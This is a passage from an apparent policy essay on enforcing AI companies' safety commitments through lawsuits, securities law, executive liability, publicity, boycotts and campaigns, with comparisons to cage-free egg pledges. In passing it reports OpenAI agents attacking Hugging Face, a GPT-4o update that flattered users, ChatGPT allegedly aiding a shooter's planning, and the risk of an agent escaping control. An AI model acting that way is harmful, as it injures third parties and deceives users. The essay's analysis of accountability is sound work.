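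A case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, shows how hard it can be to establish duty and causation. The widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She replies that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If OpenAI's arguments succeed, the case will end before a trial can examine how thoroughly the company tested ChatGPT.

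Florida's own lawsuit combines many of these allegations. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, makes ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. All except the fraudulent misrepresentation claim name OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law, four times the $2,500 per violation that California's law allows. A violation counts as wilful if the defendant should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. A million wilful violations could bring penalties of up to $10 billion. eWeek's *Florida Sues OpenAI Over Child Safety Concerns* reports that Florida wants billions in damages, and that OpenAI said in response that it trains its models to be safe for users.

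Florida cites broken safety commitments as part of its evidence that OpenAI falsely presented its testing as adequate. The complaint alleges that OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat Google by a day and cut months of safety testing to one week. Altman allegedly overruled staff who asked for more time, although OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for extensive evaluation of high-risk systems. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control future AI but delivered 1% or 2%, mostly on its worst chips.

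These promises may be hard to connect to the injuries. The Preparedness Framework mainly concerned catastrophic risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, so even a flawless evaluation under it might not have revealed how GPT-4o would talk to a suicidal teenager. The unspent computing power was for research on much more advanced systems. For the negligence claim, Florida must show that better testing would have prevented the harm, and a broken promise about a different danger does not show this. The deception claim is easier in this respect because the state only has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment.

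The case has already shown how slowly litigation moves, as it took more than three months to decide which court should hear it. OpenAI transferred it to a federal court, where it was in July (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). In September, the judge found that she had no jurisdiction and returned it to the state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

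On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction to speed things up. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, report the attorney general's view that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology. The order would stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as under deliberation and records no ruling. The full order would affect OpenAI's business more than any likely award of damages, which is also a reason to expect the court to hesitate, particularly over development that takes place in California. Florida's prosecutors are separately conducting a criminal investigation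 into ChatGPT's role in the university shooting, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued over its turn towards profit. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to work for humanity's benefit without needing to make money for investors. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion claim (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

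The verdict does not settle whether a founding promise can bind an AI company. One of OpenAI's defences was that Musk had sued too late, an argument that does not depend on what OpenAI promised. Few people could have brought the case. Musk could argue that he had given money for a stated charitable purpose, but someone who had only believed OpenAI's announcement could not. State attorneys general normally enforce charities' duties, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had already agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring.

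Musk lost, but the trial made OpenAI easier to sue. Its president, Greg Brockman, had to read from his diary in court, including a passage about switching to a for-profit company, and a former board member testified about a culture of lying. Florida's complaint, filed about two weeks after the verdict, quotes both. This adds to certainty, because outsiders usually lack testimony under oath.

Musk also controls xAI, a competitor, and critics could reasonably doubt his motives. But a competitor may still be a good enforcer, because it has money and technical knowledge, and federal law lets it sue over false advertising that costs it business. If OpenAI won customers by advertising tests it had not run, Anthropic or Google could in principle sue for the lost sales. They may prefer not to, since OpenAI's lawyers would then scrutinize their safety frameworks too.

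### When a promise reaches investors

Securities law, which governs the sale of shares and other investments, solves some of the problems that tort law has with safety commitments. An investor's loss is easy to measure in money. Investors in widely traded companies usually don't have to prove that they read a false statement, because American courts presume that the share price reflected it. A precise promise can therefore support a claim even if the investor never read the document containing it.

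Google and Meta are publicly traded, and Anthropic is preparing to join them. In November 2026 it filed an amended S-1, the document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before offering shares to the public. In it, Anthropic stated that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Its public risk report in August had suggested that its models were still below the threshold. The November statement came five days after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, so either METR's work or the discipline of a securities filing might explain the change.

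A false statement in an S-1 is riskier than one in a blog post. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can recover their losses if the document misstated a material fact or left out one needed to make it accurate. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If investors bought $50 billion of shares and the price fell by 10% because a safety claim was false, the damages could reach $5 billion, which is 5,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. But most such claims fail or settle for a small part of the loss. In recent years, securities class actions have typically settled for around $15 million.

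Under the Supreme Court's test, a false statement about safety is material only if a reasonable investor would probably consider the misstated fact important, given everything else that was known. For an event that may never happen, the Court told judges to consider both its probability and its size. If skipping a test raised the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by half a percentage point, the shareholders of a $500 billion company would lose an expected $2.5 billion, or 0.5% of its value. Many investors would consider that too little to matter. The public's expected loss would be twice as large, but securities law protects the shareholders, who can't lose more than they put in.

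Courts also use the term "puffery" for statements too vague to mislead anyone. "Safety is core to our mission" is probably puffery, but "we test every model for loss of control before release" probably is not. Statements between these two are harder to classify. In 2019 a federal appeal court dismissed a claim against the health insurer Cigna because its statements to investors about having policies to comply with the law were too generic. The coal company Massey Energy, by contrast, had repeatedly told investors how safe its mines were and given them accident figures. After an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in 2010, a judge refused to dismiss the shareholders' claims, and the case settled for $265 million.

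The Massey case is the closest precedent for an AI company that publishes test results and describes its safeguards in detail. It also shows a weakness in this kind of deterrence, because Alpha Natural Resources had bought Massey by the time of the settlement and so had to pay.

Sincere promises about the future are as hard to challenge under securities law as under California's consumer law, and Congress has given listed companies extra protection for forecasts that carry suitable warnings. This protection does not cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic has more reason than Google to be careful with its forecasts, at least for now.

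The most serious limit on shareholder suits is that the shareholders must have lost money. If a company releases a model without the promised tests and the model sells well, the share price may rise even when the truth comes out. In that case, no shareholder has a claim, even if the company's statement about testing was plainly false.

### Making executives pay

Under Section 11, directors, and the executives who sign an S-1, can also be personally liable for false statements in it unless they investigated with reasonable care. The earlier example of the manager illustrates the general case for personal liability. She gains $700,000 if a model comes out on time and loses only $1.5 million of her own wealth if the company has to pay a $1.5 billion fine, so she breaks the promise at the original 3.75% chance of a sanction. A personal fine would have to be about $17 million to change her mind.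 If the chance of a sanction rose to 17%, a personal fine of $2.6 million would be enough.

Even those fines deter an executive only if she pays them herself. Companies routinely reimburse their executives for legal costs and damages and buy insurance for the rest. But they can't serve a prison sentence for her or lift a ban on her running a company.

Arlen and Kornhauser (2023), in *Battle for Our Souls*, give a psychological reason for punishing both the company and the individuals. They argue that employees seldom weigh costs and benefits as Becker's model assumes. Most decisions are quick and intuitive, and people easily convince themselves that the choice that suits them is also ethical. The law can change this only if employees think of it when they decide. Companies largely control whether they do, because companies set deadlines and bonuses and choose whom to discipline. In a shorter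 article on the same research, Arlen and Kornhauser add that people feel less guilt when a group shares responsibility for a harmful decision. Release decisions at an AI company, made by a loyal team on a deadline with a rival about to launch, seem to fit this description well.

Arlen and Kornhauser conclude from this that a company must never profit from its employees' misconduct, or it will have no reason to change these conditions. They also conclude that individual wrongdoers must face a substantial chance of punishment, because people who decide by intuition will ignore a huge penalty that is almost never imposed. This supports putting certainty of punishment ahead of severity for individuals, but not for firms. Because the authorities rarely discover misconduct on their own, Arlen and Kornhauser would give companies large rewards for reporting it and identifying those responsible.

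The argument concerns employees who knowingly break the law. Breaking most safety commitments is not a crime, and breaking SB 53 leads only to a civil penalty on the company. An executive could go to prison over a skipped test only if a legislature had made skipping it a crime or a prosecutor showed that someone lied about it.

Slabe's proposal in Tech Policy Press would create a new crime for companies, not executives. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it. Internal use would count as deployment, so an incident like the attack on Hugging Face could qualify if the harm was large enough. The company would be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe modelled this on a British law that punishes large organisations for failing to prevent fraud. Because the company has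 the records, putting the burden of proof on it would help with the weakest steps in the chain from violation to sanction. A company that had ignored its own safety framework would struggle to prove that its precautions were reasonable.

Arlen and Kornhauser oppose this sort of defence because a compliance programme can look effective while pressure from line managers undermines it. Slabe replies to a similar argument that convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the condemnation a criminal conviction is meant to express. Both positions can be right because they concern different kinds of wrongdoing. A company should not keep the profit when an employee knowingly broke a rule to help it, even if its policies prohibited the conduct. But if a model did something nobody intended, the company has to be judged mainly on the quality of its precautions. In either case, Slabe expects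 convictions to be rare, and a promise broken without harm would not be an offence.

American law has a precedent for convicting executives who did not take part in the wrongdoing. Slabe cites *United States v. Park* (1975), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rat-contaminated food in a warehouse. Prosecutors had to show only that he had the authority to prevent the problem, and he could have defended himself by showing he was powerless to prevent it. The fine was $250. Judges have accepted such a low standard of proof largely because the penalties were small, and would probably resist it if the sentence were ten years.

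Under ordinary standards of proof, prosecutors often fail or catch someone junior. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, they charged only one individual, former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, with deceiving regulators. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in less than two hours in 2022. At an AI company, the obvious scapegoat is whoever signed the safety evaluation. Rewarding companies for naming culprits could make scapegoating more likely, because the company chooses which records to hand over first. If safety staff expect to take the blame, the careful ones may leave or refuse to sign anything.

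Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, did go to prison, on a one-year sentence. Prosecutors had recordings of his phone calls, and in 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to break mine safety rules. But it acquitted him of the more serious charges, which included lying to investors about safety. Florida has much less evidence against Altman so far. Its complaint takes many of its allegations about him from press reports, mainly one article in *The New Yorker*, and some of the people quoted there are anonymous. The state will have to persuade them to testify or find the same facts in OpenAI's records.

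A law could make proof easier by requiring the chief executive to certify, before each major release, that the company had completed the tests it promised. Congress imposed a similar requirement for company accounts in 2002, after the fraud at Enron, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false report. Certification would place responsibility with the head of the company, where the decision to release is made, and give prosecutors a specific statement to disprove. They would still have to show that the executive knew it was false. In the first major trial under the 2002 law, the jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, on every count, even though five of its former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud.

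## Whether publicity, customers and investors punish violations

Customers can leave a company on the day they read about a violation, while a court can take years to impose a fine. Investors can sell their shares, and lenders can ask for better terms. But publicity punishes a company only if people it needs believe the accusation and care enough to act on it.

If customers and investors punish violations, publicity could deter better than a fine, because it skips two of the four steps between a violation and a legal sanction. In the invented example of the $200 million delay, outsiders notice and can prove a quarter of violations, so a loss of $800 million would cancel the gain from a violation. That loss is 0.16% of the value of a $500 billion company, and most large companies' share prices move more than that on an ordinary day.

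### How to measure a lost reputation

Economists usually use share prices to estimate the damage to a company. They take the percentage change in its share price over the day or two after the news and subtract the change expected from the movement of the whole market. The remainder is the abnormal return, and multiplying it by the company's market value before the news gives the loss in dollars. Part of this loss is what investors expect the company to pay in fines, damages and legal costs. The rest is the reputational loss, mainly profit that investors expect the company to lose because customers, lenders and suppliers will avoid it or demand better terms.

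Suppose shares in a company worth $500 billion fall by 3% after a report that it skipped a promised safety test, and the market's movement explains 1 percentage point of the fall. The abnormal fall is the remaining 2%, or $10 billion. If investors expect fines, damages and legal costs of $4 billion, the reputational loss is $6 billion. If they expect these to total $10 billion, there is no reputational loss, even though the share price fell by the same amount.

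This method works badly for AI companies. The economic consultancy Brattle warns in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) that bad news about one company can raise a rival's share price. Researchers who estimate the expected change from an index that includes the rival will therefore exaggerate the fall. A more basic problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares in the summer of 2026. Analysts followed customers' spending instead, as Kitson (2026) explains in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*. xAI's parent, SpaceX, has a share price, but it also depends on rockets and satellites. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that investors lowered their valuation of SpaceX after the Democrats won the midterm elections, because of Elon Musk's ties to the Trump administration.

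*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal loss of 21% after AI incidents. But it covers only five American financial firms, so one piece of unrelated bad news could account for much of the average.

### Why the victim matters

Reputational losses can far exceed legal penalties. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 firms that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm, and the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times as large. According to a University of Washington summary, for every dollar by which a firm had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus $0.36 in expected legal penalties and $2.71 in lost reputation.

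Investors punished polluters much more lightly. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that share prices fell significantly after news of a violation, but only by about as much as the legal penalties, so the reputational loss was insignificant. According to a summary of the same title by Mirova, an investment firm, the study used 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, measured abnormal returns over two days around the first press report, and had documented fines for 148 cases. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced the result and found that in newer cases share prices fell by less and the reputational loss was again insignificant.

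Fraud and pollution differ in many ways, so these studies alone do not establish that the victim makes the difference. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, provide a closer test by comparing different victims within one industry. The market's reaction is also easier to measure in their study, because British financial regulators made a single announcement that included the penalty, whereas news of an American case often arrives in stages, from the first rumour to the settlement, and researchers have to add up the reactions. Reputational losses averaged nearly nine times the fine, but they followed misconduct that harmed customers or investors, not third parties. In an earlier version, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2011) reported that a fine for harming third parties had, if anything, a weakly positive effect on the share price.

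This makes sense because a customer who learns that a bank cheated its clients has reason to fear being next, whereas a newspaper publisher gets the same paper whether or not its supplier's mill poisoned a river. If the average ratio held, a bank fined £10 million for misleading customers would lose about £100 million in total. A regulator would have to fine the bank roughly ten times as much to impose the same loss for harming third parties. In VoxEU, Armour and colleagues also concluded that penalties should be much greater when the victims are third parties.

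Many AI safety commitments protect third parties who may never have paid the developer anything, such as people at risk from a weapon that a model helped to build or from an agent that escaped its developer's control. Theft of a model's weights is a partial exception, because investors also lose one of the company's most valuable assets. A catastrophe could also harm customers, but one customer who cancels a subscription hardly changes that risk and loses a useful product, so customers have little self-interested reason to leave.

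Companies' disclosures to investors fit this pattern. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies responsible had listed in US securities filings. The companies had listed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. They reported fewer than 2% of the actual incidents. These filings must disclose material risks, so the companies evidently do not expect harms to society to cost investors much.

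### One press release and 210 inspections

Publicity about workplace safety has had a much larger effect. In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, began issuing a press release whenever a violation led to a fine of at least $40,000. It sent these to local media and trade publications (Safety+Health, *‘Regulation by Shaming’*). *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff to isolate the effect of publicity. Workplaces fined just above and just below $40,000 probably committed similarly serious violations, but only those above the cutoff got a press release.

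OSHA's press releases improved compliance at other workplaces in the same industry within 31 miles, by 73% according to JLC's *Study*. Injuries also fell. Johnson calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. At about $3,400 each, those inspections would have cost more than $700,000.

Johnson's evidence suggests that employers feared how their workers would respond. If so, the result fits the share-price research better than it first appears to, because the people an unsafe workplace injures are the workers the employer depends on every day. The American Economic Association cautions that the decline of unions and local newspapers might weaken the effect.

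Some of the reasons OSHA's press releases worked would also apply to AI. Nearby employers read the same news and hired from the same pool of workers, as the few frontier AI companies do. But the press releases also came from an official body that had inspected the workplace, found a specific violation and set a fine. When the Midas Project accuses OpenAI of leaving risk tiers out of its safety reports, OpenAI replies that it complied, and most readers have no way to judge who is right.

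Much of the information about the Hugging Face incident came from OpenAI itself. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI's epic meltdown*, complained that the company called attacks "interactions" and did not say how many incidents there were. An official finding that a named company had skipped a named test would be closer to what Johnson studied. It would also cost a state very little and could embarrass the company even if the maximum fine were only $1 million.

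### Sales after the Hugging Face incident

The Hugging Face incident is a fair test of whether customers punish harm to a third party, because OpenAI says it did not affect its customers' data. The best available figures come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and tracks payments by more than 70,000 US businesses. In July, when OpenAI announced its role, almost 40% of those businesses were paying it. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) puts the August share at 39.8%, up 0.09 percentage points. By October the share was 40.6%, and businesses' spending on OpenAI's models, measured by use, had grown 2.1% in a month.

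These figures show no sign that customers left in large numbers, but they do not rule out a smaller loss. Nobody knows how fast OpenAI would have grown without the incident, and in August it grew more slowly than business use of AI as a whole. Technology companies are also overrepresented among Ramp's customers. Kharazian, who runs the index, estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, so a few large customers could leave without visibly changing the share of businesses that pay.

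Business customers seem to have cared more about OpenAI's product than about the attack on Hugging Face. In Сизов (2026), *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, Kharazian attributes OpenAI's growth that summer to GPT-5.6 Sol, which developers increasingly preferred and which was one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face.

The consumer figures are less informative. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) reports that daily US use fell in August by 3.9% for the leading chatbot apps and by 7.0% for Claude, but it gives no separate figure for ChatGPT. Nobody can measure investors' reaction in the days after 21 July, because OpenAI had no share price.

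Without going to court, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and complete records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). Even the full $100 million would be only half of what the company in the invented example gains from skipping its tests.

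### The ChatGPT boycott

Customers did punish OpenAI earlier in the year for a different reason, its contract with the US Department of War. OpenAI announced the contract on 28 February 2026, just after Anthropic had declined to work with the department. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements, which come from the app analytics company Sensor Tower. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% in a day, one-star reviews rose by 775%, and Claude reached the top of Apple's US app chart.

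The number of people using ChatGPT changed far less. Its daily US users fell by 13% that Saturday and by another 5% on Sunday, but the weekend may explain some of this. They were down 2% from the previous week. QuitGPT, the campaign behind the boycott, claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, but Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* notes that this included people who had only shared a message or registered on the campaign's website.

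The boycott may have had a longer effect. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) reports that ChatGPT uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April, though an app with more users will have more uninstalls. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in adoption among Ramp's businesses in April, by 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Ramp changed its method in June, so these figures are not comparable with the later ones. Claude's share of daily US chatbot app users rose from 1.3% in December to 16.6% in July.

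It is unclear how much of this the boycott caused. Businesses and consumers also switch when a rival releases a better model, and Claude's growth had begun before the contract. ChatGPT still had more than 1.1 billion monthly users in May, according to TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?*.

QuitGPT accused OpenAI of putting profit ahead of safety, but the contract did not involve a skipped test or a missing safeguard. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also moved away from earlier bans on military uses. The boycott singled out OpenAI, probably because Anthropic's refusal that same week gave customers an obvious contrast and an easy alternative. A missing risk tier gives customers neither, and explaining it to them would take several paragraphs.

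### When customers want less safety

OpenAI has responded quickly when customers disliked the product itself. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o so flattering that many users called it unusable, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that OpenAI reversed the update after a week. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and users attached to the old model objected. Sam Altman promptly brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

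In April customers were complaining about something that was also a safety concern, since a model that flatters people can also encourage their delusions. But in August customers wanted a model that OpenAI considered less safe in one respect. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as an improvement partly because it produced less "unhealthy" emotional reliance than GPT-4o, yet customers pressed the company to restore GPT-4o, and it did so for six months.

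Business buyers can also discourage safeguards. Kharazian attributes the disappointing sales of Anthropic's Fable 5 to its price and to a requirement that Anthropic keep users' data for 30 days, which he says regulators imposed. A buyer with confidential documents has good reason to dislike this, but such records can help a company investigate misuse. If the requirement was meant for that purpose, customers who avoided Fable 5 because of it were penalizing Anthropic for a safeguard.

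A large buyer could instead sign a contract that requires the developer to follow its own safety framework and lets the buyer cancel if it does not. Because 1% of businesses supply most of the revenue, a few dozen such contracts might put more pressure on a developer than a million people deleting its app. Buyers would need some way to learn about a violation, and they would have to be willing to give up the model they wanted, probably for a rival's model with similar problems. The contract would also have to name the promised tests precisely enough for a court to enforce it.

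Insurers have a more direct interest in harm to third parties, because they pay for it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording from Verisk, which drafts many of the industry's forms. This exclusion does little to enforce safety commitments, because it applies whether or not a developer kept them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI agents, instead ties its cover to an audit against its own standard. This would give a frontier developer a reason to follow its safety framework if the standard required it to and the developer needed the cover. Most insurance contracts are private, so outsiders cannot easily tell what terms frontier developers have accepted.

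### Do safety grades change anything?

A scorecard makes violations easier for customers to understand by reducing a company's conduct to a letter grade. The Future of Life Institute says its AI Safety Index is meant to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The table compares the index's two latest editions for the eight companies that appear in both. The numbers are scores out of 4, shown where published reports of the July results give them. Those reports include coverage by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

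| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- |

Only Meta's grade rose. The grades do not show whether Meta changed anything because of its earlier D, and small differences mean little because the institute had changed some of the indicators. A company can sometimes earn a better grade just by telling the reviewers more. Fortune (2025) reports that five of the eight companies answered the institute's survey for the December edition. The July reviewers criticized Meta and three other companies for weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even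 as capabilities grow* (2026).

xAI seems to have ignored its grade. When a reporter asked about the December results, it sent what looked like an automated reply, "Legacy media lies", according to an article carried by LexisNexis. Its F in July did not keep businesses away either. In October the share of Ramp's businesses that paid SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, rose by 2.2 percentage points to 6.3%, the largest gain of any AI company that month. Kharazian credits its coding tools and a popular agent. The F may have cost it some customers, but too few to stop its growth.

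A more specific public grade has changed AI products before. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photograph. IBM's system misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women, and the systems from Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ also made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In a follow-up, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had since cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by at least 17 percentage points. Amazon's system, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% of them.

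That audit gave each company one number for one product, and anyone with the photographs could check it. Fixing the problem also made the product more accurate, which gave the companies an improvement to sell. A scorecard listing which promised tests were missing for each new model could be just as specific, but a company that spends 100 days running those tests may lose customers without improving the model.

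## Campaigns by activists and employees

A campaign organizes people to press one company to meet one demand until the company gives in or the campaigners give up, whereas readers of a scorecard each decide how to respond to a bad grade. Animal welfare groups have won thousands of promises from food companies through campaigns, and have counted how many the companies kept.

### Winning a promise and enforcing it

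Campaigners start by choosing a company and a demand specific enough for anyone to tell whether the company has met it. They usually ask in private first. If talks fail, they may turn to protests or shaming in the media. The Humane League, a group that campaigns for farm animals, says this usually leads to a commitment. Someone then has to check, often for years, that the company keeps its promise.

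The company's decision resembles the break-even condition for fines. It concedes if holding out would cost at least as much as meeting the demand. But a promise to act later is cheaper than acting now. Suppose a change would cost a company $100 million, and campaigners let it promise to make the change in ten years. If the company discounts at 20% a year, the promise costs it only about $16 million today, so a campaign that threatens $20 million of damage will win. When the deadline arrives, the company faces the full $100 million and the same campaign is too weak. (These numbers are again invented.)

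Enforcing a promise can therefore take much more pressure than winning it. The promise does help campaigners, since "they broke their word" is an easier story to tell than "they should change". The egg campaigns are the best place to look for evidence of whether that advantage makes up for the extra pressure needed.

### What happened to the egg pledges

Food companies made most of their pledges to stop buying eggs from caged hens in 2015 or later, and 2025 was the most common deadline. In *Crunch time for cage-free*, Bollard and Buckland (2025) counted more than 2,700 companies with such pledges and found that more than 1,400 had already fulfilled them. Bollard works for Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the campaigns, but the article names companies that backtracked, including Walmart, Kroger and Target.

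According to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, campaigners treat a cage-free egg pledge as fulfilled once the company publicly announces that all its eggs come from cage-free farms. They confirm this by checking the company's published reports, asking its suppliers, or using outside audits. Campaigners also track the Better Chicken Commitment, a more demanding pledge that covers chickens raised for meat. Its five requirements include more space, slower-growing breeds and outside verification.

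| Pledge | Deadline | Date of count | Share fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cage-free eggs | 2023 or earlier | April 2024 | 89% |
| Cage-free eggs | 2024 or earlier | July 2025 | 92% |
| Cage-free eggs | 2025 or earlier | February 2026 | 64% |
| Better Chicken Commitment | 2025 or earlier | February 2026 | 6% |

Sarfas (2025) wrote in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* that the 92% rate boded well for hens, but it turned out to be a poor guide to the next deadline. The 64% figure overstates how well companies did on pledges due in 2025, because it includes all the older pledges. If the two groups are about equally large, only about 35% of the 2025 pledges had been fulfilled by February. Some of the rest may just be late, since the count came two months after the deadline. The rate probably also fell because companies that could switch easily chose early deadlines.

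The percentages also count companies rather than hens. A reader pointed out to Betts, who had presented the 92% figure, that it would overstate progress if the biggest egg buyers kept fewer of their promises. That seems to have happened in the United States. Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren't cage-free* (2026) reports that supermarkets, which sell more than half of the country's eggs, have largely failed to keep their pledges, while fast-food chains and university caterers have done much better.

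Even so, about 45% of American hens were cage-free in 2025, up from about 13% a decade earlier. It is harder to say how much of this the pledges caused, because ten states have also restricted cages or the sale of caged eggs. *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards* uses data from 44 countries over 13 years and controls for laws and bird flu. It estimates that each additional pledge in a country raises the cage-free share of hens by 0.035 percentage points. Rethink Priorities gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.06, so a hundred pledges would add between 1 and 6 points. The researchers also tested whether changes in housing led to pledges, but campaigners may still have chosen countries where farmers were about to go cage-free anyway.

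Target's prices allow a more direct comparison of a promise with a law. Bollard and Buckland found that Target's cheapest cage-free eggs cost $4.69 a dozen in Chicago, $1.70 more than its cheapest caged eggs. In Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99. Cage-free eggs cost farmers only 19 cents more a dozen to produce than caged eggs. Target had made the same cage-free promise in both states and blamed high prices for not keeping it, but Michigan's law had already made Target switch there.

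Companies have also kept their word better in some regions than others. According to *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, 99.2% of IHG's US hotels met the hotel group's pledge in 2025, compared with none in Greater China. Unilever uses only cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania is 7%, and it has said it will end its global commitment. The less developed supply in much of Asia is a real obstacle, but Unilever presumably knew about it when it made the commitment.

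The clearest attempt to enforce a pledge targeted Ahold Delhaize, a Dutch company that owns Food Lion, Stop & Shop and other American supermarkets. In late 2024 it moved its cage-free egg deadline from 2025 to 2032. Campaigners spent about a year protesting at its headquarters and running Super Bowl advertisements in New England, where many of its shops are. In March 2026 the company agreed to two-year benchmarks, annual progress reports and signs marking its cage-free eggs, but it kept the 2032 deadline. Ahold Delhaize USA's *Advancing Animal Welfare* also makes the final goals subject to the rules of WIC, a federal nutrition programme.

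Josh Balk, whose group helped run the campaign, called the difference "night and day". The new terms will make another failure easier to spot. But the campaign, one of the movement's most concentrated, did not make up any of the seven lost years, even though the product costs 19 cents a dozen more to make.

### Which protests hurt a company

Research on protests suggests that press coverage matters more than crowd size. The sociologists Brayden King and Sarah Soule studied protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, they found that newspaper stories about a protest lowered the company's share price by 0.4% to 1.0% on average, with larger falls after longer stories. They had expected bigger protests and boycotts to do more damage but found no such effect, BYU News reports.

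A fall of 0.4% to 1.0% would take $2 billion to $5 billion off the value of a $500 billion company, far more than the $200 million that the company in the earlier example gains by skipping its tests. But these figures probably overstate the threat to an AI company. King and Soule found that protests had more influence when they were about workers or consumers, and most of OpenAI's safety commitments protect other people. They also found that protests did less harm to companies the press already covered heavily, and OpenAI gets more coverage than almost any company. Part of the fall may also occur because investors expect the company to give in and pay for what protesters want.

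A company's share price does not show whether it gives in to a boycott. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) cites estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. King had earlier found that concessions were most likely when a boycott got a lot of media attention, especially if the company's reputation had recently declined. The 2011 article examines what made American boycotts disruptive between 1990 and 2005. Public demonstrations and celebrity endorsements brought more coverage but had no effect on the share price. Large companies were more vulnerable to both negative coverage and share price losses, while spare resources helped protect a company's share price.

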